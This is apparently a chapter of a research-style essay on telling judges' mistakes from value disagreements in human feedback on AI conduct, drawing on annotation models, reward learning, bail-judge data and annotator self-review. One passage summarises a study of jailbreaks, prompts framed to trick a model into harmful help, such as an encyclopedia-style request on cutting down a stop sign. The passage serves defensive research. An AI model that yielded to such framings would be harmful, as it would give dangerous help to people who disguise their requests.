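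For the same reason, the curve gives a useful minimum for error but not a useful maximum, since in principle the majority could be wrong in every determinate case. Fischman suggests that an observer could lower the maximum by assuming that a decision nearly all judges would reach must be correct. This assumption has some appeal in law, where one theory holds that a consensus among judges is part of what makes something the law. It has less appeal for rulings on AI conduct, where nearly all judges could agree and still be wrong because they read the same incomplete log. For example, they might approve of an agent's report because the log omits that the employee had already corrected the claim.

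### Groups of judges who diverge together

Annotation projects can give the same item to several people more easily than courts can. Everyone then sees the same record, although annotators may still fill its gaps with different guesses. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of statistical models for such data, contrasts models that estimate one hidden true label with models that treat disagreement as systematic variation between annotators. The first kind can discount a minority view as carelessness, and the second can treat careless labels as an annotator's actual view.

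Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tried to avoid both problems. Their model sorts annotators into groups, for instance by age or education, and assumes that each group has one true label for each item. It also gives every annotator a competence, the probability that they pay attention to a given item. An attentive annotator gives the group's true label, while an inattentive one picks a label by personal habit, which may match the true label by luck. The software searches for the group labels and competences that make the actual annotations most probable. An annotator who keeps disagreeing with their own group gets a low competence and less influence, but a group that disagrees with the other groups keeps its own label.

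Suppose finance staff and employee representatives judge the same logs, and the representatives regularly condemn reports based on private messages while the finance staff approve of those reports. An older model that allows only one true label per item would rate the smaller group as unreliable. NUTMEG would record a separate answer for each group and could rate both as competent.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the truth. They simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, labelling 500 items with five annotations per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, five standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG stayed accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the single-truth model it builds on.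 A manager relying on MACE's scores could easily have judged good annotators to be incompetent.

But the method needs enough people from each group. In simulations where about 10% of annotations came from inattention and the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items, five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of the annotators. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 annotations per item did not reach that accuracy.

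Small groups are a problem because there may be few other rulings to check an error against. An employee representative who pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise chooses at random between "approve" and "condemn" will give the group's true ruling 90% of the time. If no other representative saw the log, the odds that this one ruling reflects the group's view are nine to one. A single misread address can therefore enter the data as the opinion of employee representatives, with fairly high confidence.

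In the simulations, the model also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they almost never did, and underestimated it when they almost always did. If most conflicts about an AI's conduct come from mistakes, the overestimation would make value disagreement look more common than it is.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose age, gender, race and education were known. They trained language models on NUTMEG's labels and tested how well the models predicted the spread of ratings from a separate set of annotators. The labels improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers read the offensiveness examples and found that most were highly subjective. Some people took offence at an encouraging remark because of its vulgar language, while others excused an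 unkind remark as sarcasm. These differences apparently didn't correspond to demographic groups.

NUTMEG treats every departure from a judge's own group as noise, which seriously limits its use for separating values from mistakes. If an employee representative consistently put honesty about money above loyalty to coworkers, and other representatives disagreed, the model would give that representative a low competence estimate.

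The opposite failure is just as likely. Suppose that all the employee representatives read the logs in a program that cuts off long email addresses, so that a message to one manager looks like a message to the whole department. They condemn report after report. Their rulings are consistent within the group and different from everyone else's, which NUTMEG treats as the sign of a genuine perspective. The labels alone don't show whether a group shares a mistake or a value. Someone would have to check what the representatives thought they were reading.

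*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who agree with each other, which avoids forcing them into demographic categories. An honest dissenter could then be grouped with others who hold the same view. But everyone who misread the address could also form a group based on their shared mistake, whatever their jobs.

### What training on comparisons hides

Much of the human feedback that shapes AI systems consists of comparisons between two possible answers, rather than verdicts on single actions. Developers record which answer people prefer and use these preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The reward model's input usually includes the answers but not who compared them or why.

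*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that standard training combines preferences across hidden contexts using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

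Suppose judges rank three things an agent could do about a padded expense claim: ask the employee about it, report it to the manager, or say nothing. Sixty percent rank asking first, silence second and reporting last. The other 40% rank reporting first, asking second and silence last.

| Option | Wins against asking | Wins against reporting | Wins against silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
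| Ask the employee | – | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Report to the manager | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 60% | – | 30% |

The reward model will score asking highest, then reporting, then silence, even though 60% of judges would rather the agent stay silent than report the claim. Reporting outscores silence because its supporters also prefer it to asking, while nobody prefers silence to asking.

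A standard reward model uses the difference between two options' scores to predict the probability that one will beat the other. Ignoring a small penalty on large scores, the best fit makes each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An option's predicted total rises with its score, so the option with the most wins must get the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a model free to give any option any score.

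The table doesn't show why the judges split 60 to 40. The 40% may have been judging agents at firms with a written duty to report, or they may put honesty about money above everything else, or the other 60% may have misread the manager's address as a mailing list. All three situations produce the same comparisons, and so the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context covers all three, since it includes unseen facts, diverse preferences and irrational choices.

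Comparisons also lose information about how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to leave this information out, even though it is very valuable to the students who need it.

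The researchers proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit using only comparisons, however many it has. For example, if mentioning the grants makes an answer one point worse for each of the 80% of users who don't need them and ten points better for each of the other 20%, the average user gains 1.2 points. If the answer is only two points better for the 20%, the average user loses 0.4 points. In both cases, 80% of users prefer an answer without the grants, so the comparisons are identical even though the better answer differs.

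Hidden context does not distort the ranking in this way if it acts like random noise that affects every option equally, because the reward model still ranks the options by their average value. Scattered mistakes by individual judges may therefore do little damage in a large dataset. Mistakes that favour one kind of answer can still distort the ranking, as can unrecorded facts and minority values that matter more for some answers than others.

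Judges may also exploit the voting rule. Under the Borda count, a judge who wants the agent to report may gain by ranking asking last, below silence, because this lowers the score of the main alternative to reporting. Such a ruling doesn't show the judge's real view, so it doesn't fit any of the three explanations: error, context difference or value disagreement.

### Measuring the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, a method they call *distributional preference learning*. The range can be estimated even though each person only picks a winner, because wide and narrow ranges produce different patterns of wins and losses. An answer that everyone finds mediocre loses to nearly every excellent answer and beats nearly every terrible one. An answer that half the judges love and half hate will sometimes beat an excellent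 answer and sometimes lose to a terrible one. The reward model can learn this pattern from data that doesn't identify the judges.

In one version, each answer's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that answer a beats answer b is Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A large σ for either answer pushes this probability towards one half. Because σ measures disagreement that the visible text cannot explain, rather than uncertainty from too few comparisons, more data will not necessarily shrink it.

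The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. For part of it, people had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and for the rest, the less harmful one. The combined training data didn't show which instruction applied. The researchers then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but the hidden difference in instructions lowered it to 0.53 for the two together.

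The figure is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much hidden context they contain. A second version of the method, which divides the scores into a fixed set of values, gave an r² of 0.63 for the helpfulness data and 0.41 for the combined data. Both versions showed less hidden context in the helpfulness data, but their estimates of the amount differed widely.

A wide spread of scores can also be a warning sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average score because it was more helpful, but its scores were also more spread out. When the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, the second version preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreaks, compared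 with 25% for a standard reward model. It was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions. Without this ranking method, it chose the harmful answer more often than the standard model.

The researchers in that experiment already knew the hidden context, but a developer who finds a wide spread in ordinary feedback usually won't. If scores for "report to the manager" vary widely, the developer knows that something beyond the visible text affected the comparisons, but the cause could be missing policies, misread addresses or a real dispute about loyalty. Whatever the cause, ranking by the low end of the range would make an agent avoid reporting, even where the firm requires a report or the objections come from a misreading. The researchers recommend that people read the answers with the widest spreads before a model is released, which at least gives them a chance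 to spot the cause.

### From many rulings to a single pair

None of these methods can determine why two particular rulings conflict. Suppose every asylum claim has one right answer, so that at least a fifth of the New York decisions were wrong. When two of the judges disagree on a claim, one of them must be mistaken, but the approval rates don't show which, because even the judge who grants 2% of claims may be right to deny this one.

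The pattern can still help a curator decide where to look first. Judge A approves of 70% of the reports and judge B of 40%. If the company gives both judges the same log, and A approves while B condemns, the conflict fits their general tendencies. B may require stronger grounds for reporting a colleague, and that stricter standard could reflect either a value or a habitual mistake.

If A is usually more lenient than B but condemns something B approves, a difference in strictness can't explain the conflict, because a judge who was merely more lenient would approve everything B approves. Either one of them made a mistake, or they see different things in the log, or they rank the considerations differently. Thomas and Ginsburg split against their usual tendencies in this way in 4% of their cases. Conflicts like these are good candidates for a follow-up question to both judges.

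## Can a judge's values be told apart from the judge's mistakes?

Patterns across many rulings can show that a judge is unusually strict, but not whether the strictness comes from values or from a habit of misreading logs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even someone who knew how a judge would rule on every possible log could not work out from this alone what the judge cares about, because the same rulings fit any values.

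### Any values fit any rulings

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner. The *reward* R represents the person's values as a score for each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those values into choices, and includes the person's skills, biases and blind spots. Applying p to R produces the person's behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

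Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

This may look like a trick, so consider a judge who condemns every report that nobody asked for. At least three explanations fit.

| How the judge chooses | What the judge values | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
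| Competently: picks the ruling that best serves the judge's values | Dislikes unrequested reports | Condemn |
| Perversely: picks the ruling that serves those values worst | Likes unrequested reports | Condemn |
| Rigidly: condemns whatever the values are | Anything, or nothing | Condemn |

The three judges would agree on every possible log, so no further rulings could separate them. Most people would dismiss the last two explanations at once, relying on what they already believe about people rather than on the rulings.

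The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a judge mistakes a manager's address for a mailing list and condemns the agent's message. The natural explanation is that the judge values discretion and misread the log. But a judge who never makes mistakes, and who objects to any message sent to an address that looks like a mailing list, would give the same rulings. This second explanation treats the misreading as a value, and an AI that accepted it would learn to avoid messaging managers whose addresses look like mailing lists.

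False beliefs can also hide a person's values when the person acts sensibly on those beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe she will probably win, because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe his confidence suggests that he has the unlikely hand. Calling makes sense in either case, although the motives are opposites. Similarly, one judge may condemn a report because they want to protect the employee and expect the report to lead to a dismissal, while another may condemn it because they want the employee punished and expect the manager to hush the matter up.

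Better reasoning can't protect an AI that has to act on such evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two worlds would produce exactly the same record, but the AI should report in one and stay silent in the other. Any procedure that uses only the record must behave the same way in both. Its chance of reporting and its chance of staying silent add up to at most one, so in at least one world it picks the wrong action at least half the time. The proof still holds if the AI has more records of the same kind.

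The proof applies only if the records are identical. In practice, asking the judge a question that would get different answers in the two worlds often works, but the theorem still holds because answers are behaviour too. A perverse judge would misdescribe their values, and a rigid one would recite a reason without holding it. Questions help only if we assume that people's answers are a fair guide to what they care about. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against assuming this, since people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases.

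### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Many theories usually fit any set of observations, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest, which is called Occam's razor. Perhaps the perverse judge and the rigid judge are needlessly complicated explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity based on the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

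In the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits a judge's rulings, running the planner on the reward produces the rulings, so a program that outputs the rulings needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. Adding a few lines to that program gives a rigid judge, whose planner always outputs those rulings and whose reward is zero everywhere. The rigid judge is therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation of the rulings.

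A few different lines of code produce a judge who values only giving exactly the rulings they give. The reward is one for each of those rulings and zero for anything else, and the planner picks the ruling with the highest reward. This explanation is also close to the minimum length, and it makes mistakes impossible by definition.

Any explanation of a judge's rulings has an opposite that predicts the same rulings. The opposite reverses the sign of every score in the reward and uses a planner that reverses the signs back before it chooses. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. A preference for short programs might slightly favour one of the two versions, but nothing ensures that it favours the right one.

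Armstrong and Mindermann considered several fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, because the program for the rigid judge also runs quickly. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the rigid judge, who has the simplest possible reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the judge who wants only to give their own rulings. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude both judges, but an explanation could still combine them by using one for half the cases and the other for the rest.

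The result depends on the language used to write the programs. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct pair with the single symbol "0" and makes every other pair extremely long. Occam's razor would then select the correct pair, but only because the designer already knew the answer. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little space. What makes a language reasonable is an open question.

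Their argument that the correct explanation is much more complicated than the simplest one is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases contains a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences exactly. This shows that the correct explanation is complicated, but behaviour is complicated too, so a judge's actual concerns and habits might still be the shortest way to generate their rulings. Even then, the version with all the signs reversed would be only slightly longer.

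### The assumptions people share

If neither data nor simplicity can distinguish a judge's values from the judge's mistakes, doing so requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people value or how they go wrong that cannot be inferred from their behaviour. They connect this need to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

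Yet people judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If a colleague misread an address, hardly anyone who saw it would conclude that the colleague dislikes managers with long names. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions that seem so obvious that programmers may build them into a system without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. One such assumption is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste when they conflict. A curator who deletes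 a ruling because the judge "clearly misread the log" may well be right to do so, but has built in the assumption that nobody could care what an address looks like.

Defining an error as a ruling that the judge who made it would withdraw also requires a normative assumption, that what judges say after a careful second look is better evidence of their standards than what they said first. Few people would object to this assumption, but no collection of rulings could prove it.

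Agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They cite another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A curator whose assumptions seem obvious to everyone in the office may find that judges elsewhere distinguish mistakes from values differently.

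The most common normative assumption in research is that people choose more or less rationally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that rely on it, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both often use the same formula to allow for behaviour that isn't perfectly consistent. For a judge who values approving at a and condemning at c, the formula gives the probability of approval as

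exp(a/σ) / (exp(a/σ) + exp(c/σ)),

where a larger σ makes the rulings less predictable. If a exceeds c by twice σ, the judge approves 88% of the time.

Economists and machine-learning researchers can interpret the other 12% differently. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and σ reflects things they can see but the researcher can't. In some machine-learning models, the 12% are mistakes. For rulings on seemingly identical logs, the condemnations would be due to context differences under the first interpretation and to errors under the second. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires a reason beyond fit.

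How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences also depends on which assumption the observer makes. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer who assumes this kind of noisy choice can, given enough data, estimate how strongly the person prefers one option to another, because the person will choose a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. If the observer assumes only that the person learns from experience, so that their average loss compared with the best strategy shrinks towards zero, the observer can generally identify the person's favourite action in each situation but not how the other actions compare. The stronger assumption, noisy choice, is less realistic because it requires the person to know the value of every option precisely and then choose noisily. It also treats mistakes as random, so a judge who misreads every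 address in the same way will appear to have a strong preference.

### What one assumption revealed about bail judges

A more limited assumption can sometimes reveal mistakes without specifying anyone's values in detail. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a method for this and applies it to New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's rules, they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. When a judge's decisions look wrong to an outsider, the outsider may not know three things, which correspond closely to error, context difference and value disagreement.

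| What the outsider doesn't know | Example in a bail decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the judge's beliefs are accurate | The judge underestimates the risk from people with a record of missed court dates | Error |
| What private information the judge had | The judge learned something in the courtroom that the data omit | Context difference |
| What the judge prefers | The judge thinks it especially bad to detain young people | Value disagreement |

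Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions can be consistent with accurate beliefs unless the researcher restricts both the judge's preferences and the judge's private information. Suppose a judge releases many high-risk defendants and detains many low-risk ones. If every recorded feature may affect the judge's preferences, perhaps the judge is more lenient towards people with the features of the first group. If the judge may have had any private information, perhaps the judge could see that every detained defendant would have fled.

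He deals with the first possibility with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some feature of a case may change what a judge believes but not what the judge cares about. For example, a defendant's record of missed court dates may affect how risky the judge thinks release is, but not how bad the judge thinks it is to detain someone who would have turned up. Race, age or the seriousness of the charge may affect both.

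The second possibility arises because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Comparison with a more lenient judge can limit how many of them would have missed court. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with similar records and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. A more lenient judge, randomly assigned a comparable 100, releases 90, of whom 12 miss court. If the other 10 would all have missed court too, the total would be 22, so that is the upper limit for this group. The same limit applies to the first judge's defendants, apart from chance differences between the groups. Since 6 of the 22 are among those the first judge released, at most 16 of the 40 detained, or 40%, would have missed court.

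Suppose the same judge also releases some people with a long record of missed court dates, and half of them miss court again. If the people in both groups are the same race and age, and nothing else affects the judge's preferences, the judge has made a mistake. A judge with accurate beliefs would release people whose risk is below some threshold and detain those whose risk is above it. The average risk in any released group could then be no higher than the threshold, and the average in any detained group no lower. Here the threshold would have to be at least 50% to fit the released group and at most 40% to fit the detained group, which is impossible. Private information can't explain this, because the same limits on the averages would apply whatever the judge had learned.

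Rambachan calls this a misranking. It is especially useful because we can identify it without knowing the judge's threshold. A judge who hates detention and a judge who hates missed court dates would both get better results by detaining more of the riskier group and releasing more of the safer one. A misranking therefore comes close to showing an error by the judge's own standards.

The method still assumes that judges dislike releasing people who then miss court and dislike detaining people who would have appeared. Without this assumption, a judge might want defendants to flee, and the same decisions could be a competent way to pursue that goal. Hardly anyone will object to the assumption, so it is a good example of a shared normative one.

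### How many judges made mistakes?

Rambachan had data on about 569,000 decisions by 265 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. Each combination of recorded features had only about four cases, too few to compare directly. He therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort the cases into ten levels of predicted risk. He then looked for misrankings between these levels under four versions of the exclusion restriction.

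| Features that may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The last column allows for the possibility that some of the 25 judges might fail by chance. Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, clarify that this means at least five of the 25 busiest judges. The other judges may also have made mistakes, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted preference or private information could explain.

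The judges who failed the test tended to underreact to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Their largest misrankings all involved defendants at these two extremes, and most involved Black defendants. Comparing judges requires that they receive similar cases. Rambachan's checks supported this for every group except young Black defendants, where the measured differences were small. That exception is a reason for some caution about where the mistakes occurred.

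The method also separates judges' preferences from their inaccurate stereotypes, which other tests of bail decisions combine. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), who studied racial discrimination by the city's bail judges, use "racial bias" for both. That makes sense if the aim is to find unfair treatment, since the defendant suffers either way. But better information might correct a false stereotype, and there's no reason to expect it to change a hostile preference.

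The judges' mistakes did not justify overriding them in every case. Rambachan compared their decisions with an algorithm's, using a measure that counted both missed court dates and detentions and assumed the worst about what the data didn't show. When the algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test only for defendants at the extremes of risk, the result was never worse and sometimes 20% better. Replacing those judges for all defendants made the result up to 25% worse under some weightings of missed court dates and detentions. The judges may have had useful information about defendants in the middle range that the algorithm lacked. Similarly, when a curator of rulings on AI finds that a judge makes a habitual mistake, it may be better to correct the affected rulings than to discard all of the judge's rulings.

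### When the assumption is wrong

A judge with accurate beliefs can still fail the test if their preferences violate the exclusion restriction, so Rambachan and Ludwig describe it as a joint test of accurate beliefs and that restriction. Their example is family circumstances, which the data don't record. Suppose that people who care for small children are more likely to miss court, and that a judge is also especially reluctant to detain them. The judge might release them while judging their risk accurately. In the data, this value would look like a failure to recognise risky defendants.

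Rambachan suggests that researchers can defend an exclusion restriction by following earlier studies, by appealing to legal or social norms about what should not influence a judge's preferences, or by repeating the test under several restrictions. He repeated the test under four restrictions in New York, and the finding of at least 20% held under all four.

Because the test appeals to norms, it can count a disagreement about values as an error. If the law forbids judges to favour parents, a judge who does so anyway has made an error in Fischman's sense, but hasn't necessarily mispredicted anything. Similarly, if a company declares some feature irrelevant to rulings on its AI, it should not assume that judges who respond to that feature have misunderstood the case, because they may have understood it and disagreed with the company.

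### From bail to moral rulings

A released defendant either appears in court or doesn't, so researchers can compare a bail judge's apparent beliefs with what happened. Many moral rulings have no such outcome to compare with. For example, no later event shows whether loyalty to a colleague matters more than honesty about money.

Many rulings on AI conduct contain a prediction or a guess about facts. Suppose an accounting agent reports a suspicious claim that might be fraud or a typing error, and a judge approves only if the agent had good enough grounds. A judge who thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as an unreported fraud will require a probability of fraud above 80%, while one who thinks they are equally bad will require a probability above 50%. If h is how bad the judge thinks a false accusation is, and b is how bad the judge thinks an unreported fraud is, the threshold is h/(h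 + b).

Two judges can disagree because they see the facts differently or because they have different values. If both require an 80% probability of fraud, but one thinks the probability is 90% and the other 60%, they disagree about the facts. If both think the probability is 70%, but one requires 80% and the other 50%, they disagree about values. In both cases one judge finds fraud and the other doesn't, so the verdicts alone don't show the reason for the disagreement. A company could find the reason by asking judges for their probability estimates along with their verdicts, if it trusts their answers.

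Where the facts eventually come out, the company can also look for misrankings. This may be easier than in the bail study, because the company can investigate every suspicious claim, whether or not a judge approved of the report, while nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have appeared. Suppose a judge condemns reports based on photographed receipts and approves of reports based on digital ones. The sums are similar, but 90% of the reports with photographed receipts turn out to concern real fraud, compared with only 60% of those with digital receipts. If the format of a receipt affects only how convincing the judge finds it, the judge has ranked the evidence wrongly, whatever threshold they use.

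The same test would mislead if the reports that the judge condemned relied on private messages. Such messages may be excellent evidence of fraud, but reading them is an intrusion. A judge could condemn the reports for that reason while knowing that 95% of them are true. An exclusion restriction that is plausible for a receipt's format is therefore implausible for its source, and no statistic in the case base can distinguish the two cases.

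In some conflicts, the judges have nothing to predict. Both may know that the employee padded the claim, that only the manager read the message, and what happened afterwards. If every remaining feature of the case may matter to them for its own sake, judges who made no mistakes could have given any pattern of rulings.

People may still be able to agree that certain features, such as the order in which the logs appear on the screen, should affect neither a judge's beliefs nor their values. If a judge approves of a report that comes first in the queue but condemns the same report when it follows a harmless case, the order has probably influenced the judge in a way they would not endorse. Recognizing this doesn't require knowing any later outcome. But unless the judge regards the case as a toss-up, one of the two rulings is a mistake, and the assumption that order shouldn't matter doesn't show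 which.

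## How can a mistaken ruling be recognised without an answer key?

A curator can rarely check a ruling on an AI's conduct against a later outcome, as Rambachan could with bail decisions. But an error is a ruling that the person who made it would withdraw, so the curator can test for error more directly by showing that person the facts and reasons and asking them to rule again.

### How a ruling goes wrong

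Judges make several kinds of mistake, and evidence that reveals one kind may not reveal another. The examples in the table concern the padded expense claim.

| Mistake | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | The judge takes the manager's address for a mailing list | Comparing the judge's stated reason with the log |
| Misapplied instructions | Asked to rule on the agent, the judge condemns the employee's dishonesty | Asking which instruction the ruling follows |
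| Inattention | The judge means to approve but clicks "condemn" | Repeating the case, or adding cases with an obvious answer |
| Faulty inference | The judge concludes that the agent must have been spying, because it found something | Asking for the steps, then offering a counterargument |
| Overlooked consideration | The judge thinks written duties matter but forgets that this firm has one | Mentioning the duty and asking again |

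An overlooked consideration is the hardest mistake to find, because a reason that never occurred to the judge won't appear in the judge's explanation. The curator has to guess what the judge missed and mention it. Even if the judge then changes the ruling, that doesn't prove the first ruling was mistaken, since mentioning a fact can also suggest that it ought to matter.

Inattention is easier to detect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Some pairs were "catch items" with two identical responses, and others were repeated in reverse order after a long delay. Anyone who rates identical texts as different isn't reading them. These checks need no answer key for the difficult items, but an annotator who passes them all can still misread a particular case.

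### Asking the authors again

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents the clearest attempt to separate error from valid variation, a dataset called VariErr. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The researchers took 500 items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

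Four annotators labelled the items separately. They could give an item more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, with no names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it approves their own explanation when they see it again. A single approval is enough to keep the label, but "I don't know" does not count as approval. Annotators failed to approve 221 of their 1,933 explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors, or about 15%.

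Some of these were simple mistakes. For a premise about Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia, one annotator chose "entailment" because both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", though neither sentence has such a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote this explanation, later rejected it. Without the explanation, the label would have looked like an unusual reading of the text.

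Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried peer review, in which an explanation passes if at least two of the other three annotators approve it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Stage | Explanations kept | Different labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After self-review | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
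| After peer review | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The rise to 0.50 is informative because nobody asked the annotators to agree. They judged their own explanations one at a time, and the labels they withdrew tended to be ones the others didn't share. The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence because peer review removes labels that most of the other annotators reject, which would raise agreement even if those labels were sound.

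### Why authors and peers give different answers

In one item, the premise was that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Annotator 2 labelled this a contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others chose neutral, and one of them explained that the premise gives only the lowest price. In the second round, annotator 2 rejected the contradiction label, apparently having seen the point, but two of the other three annotators approved it, so peer review would have kept it.

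In another item, the premise was that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis was that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. The table shows who approved each explanation in the second round.

| Author and label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Self-review | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2: entailment, since savouring implies delight | Yes | Yes | No | No | Pass | Fail |
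| Annotator 1: neutral, since delight is unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Annotator 3: neutral, since they may be delighted or tortured | No | No | Yes | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Annotator 4: contradiction, since "savor" means understand | No | No | Don't know | No | Fail | Fail |

Annotator 1 had changed sides, which left two people for entailment and two for neutral. The two neutral explanations received the same verdicts from all four people, but self-review kept one and peer review kept the other, because peer review leaves out the author's vote. When four people split evenly, an explanation has only one supporter among the other three if its author still believes it, so it fails peer review. If its author has abandoned it, it has two supporters and passes.

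Peers are more useful for deciding which annotators to ask again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few approvals they had received from peers. Of the 100 lowest, 47 were errors according to the annotators who had given them, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. When the labels were ranked by how rarely 100 crowdworkers, who saw no explanations, had chosen them, the lowest 100 included 35 errors. So three peers who read the explanations were better at spotting errors than 100 crowdworkers who didn't, but more than half of the 100 labels the peers approved least were still defended by an annotator who had given them.

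Whether an explanation passes peer review also depends on who reviews it, so one that failed might have passed with other reviewers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr judgments and found that the four annotators differed considerably in how strictly they judged explanations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the annotators also used the three labels in different proportions, and concluded that they were not interchangeable.

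The choice between self-review and peer review matters most for minority views. Suppose an employee representative condemns the agent on grounds of loyalty among coworkers, and three finance staff review that ruling. If two of them think loyalty has no place in accounting, the ruling fails peer review, even though the representative has misread nothing and would give the same ruling again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this problem by using only self-review to define errors.

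### What self-review gets wrong

Self-review can't catch a mistake that the judge makes confidently both times. If a judge's email program cuts off long addresses, the judge will misread the manager's address again a month later. Seeing other people's explanations may help, as it apparently did with the newspaper prices, but only if one of them mentions the relevant fact. Neither kind of review will catch a mistake that everyone makes.

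People also differ in how readily they admit mistakes. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of an explanation being withdrawn depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. An annotator one standard deviation above average had about three times the average odds of withdrawing an explanation. This estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that a judge who withdraws few rulings may be stubborn rather than accurate.

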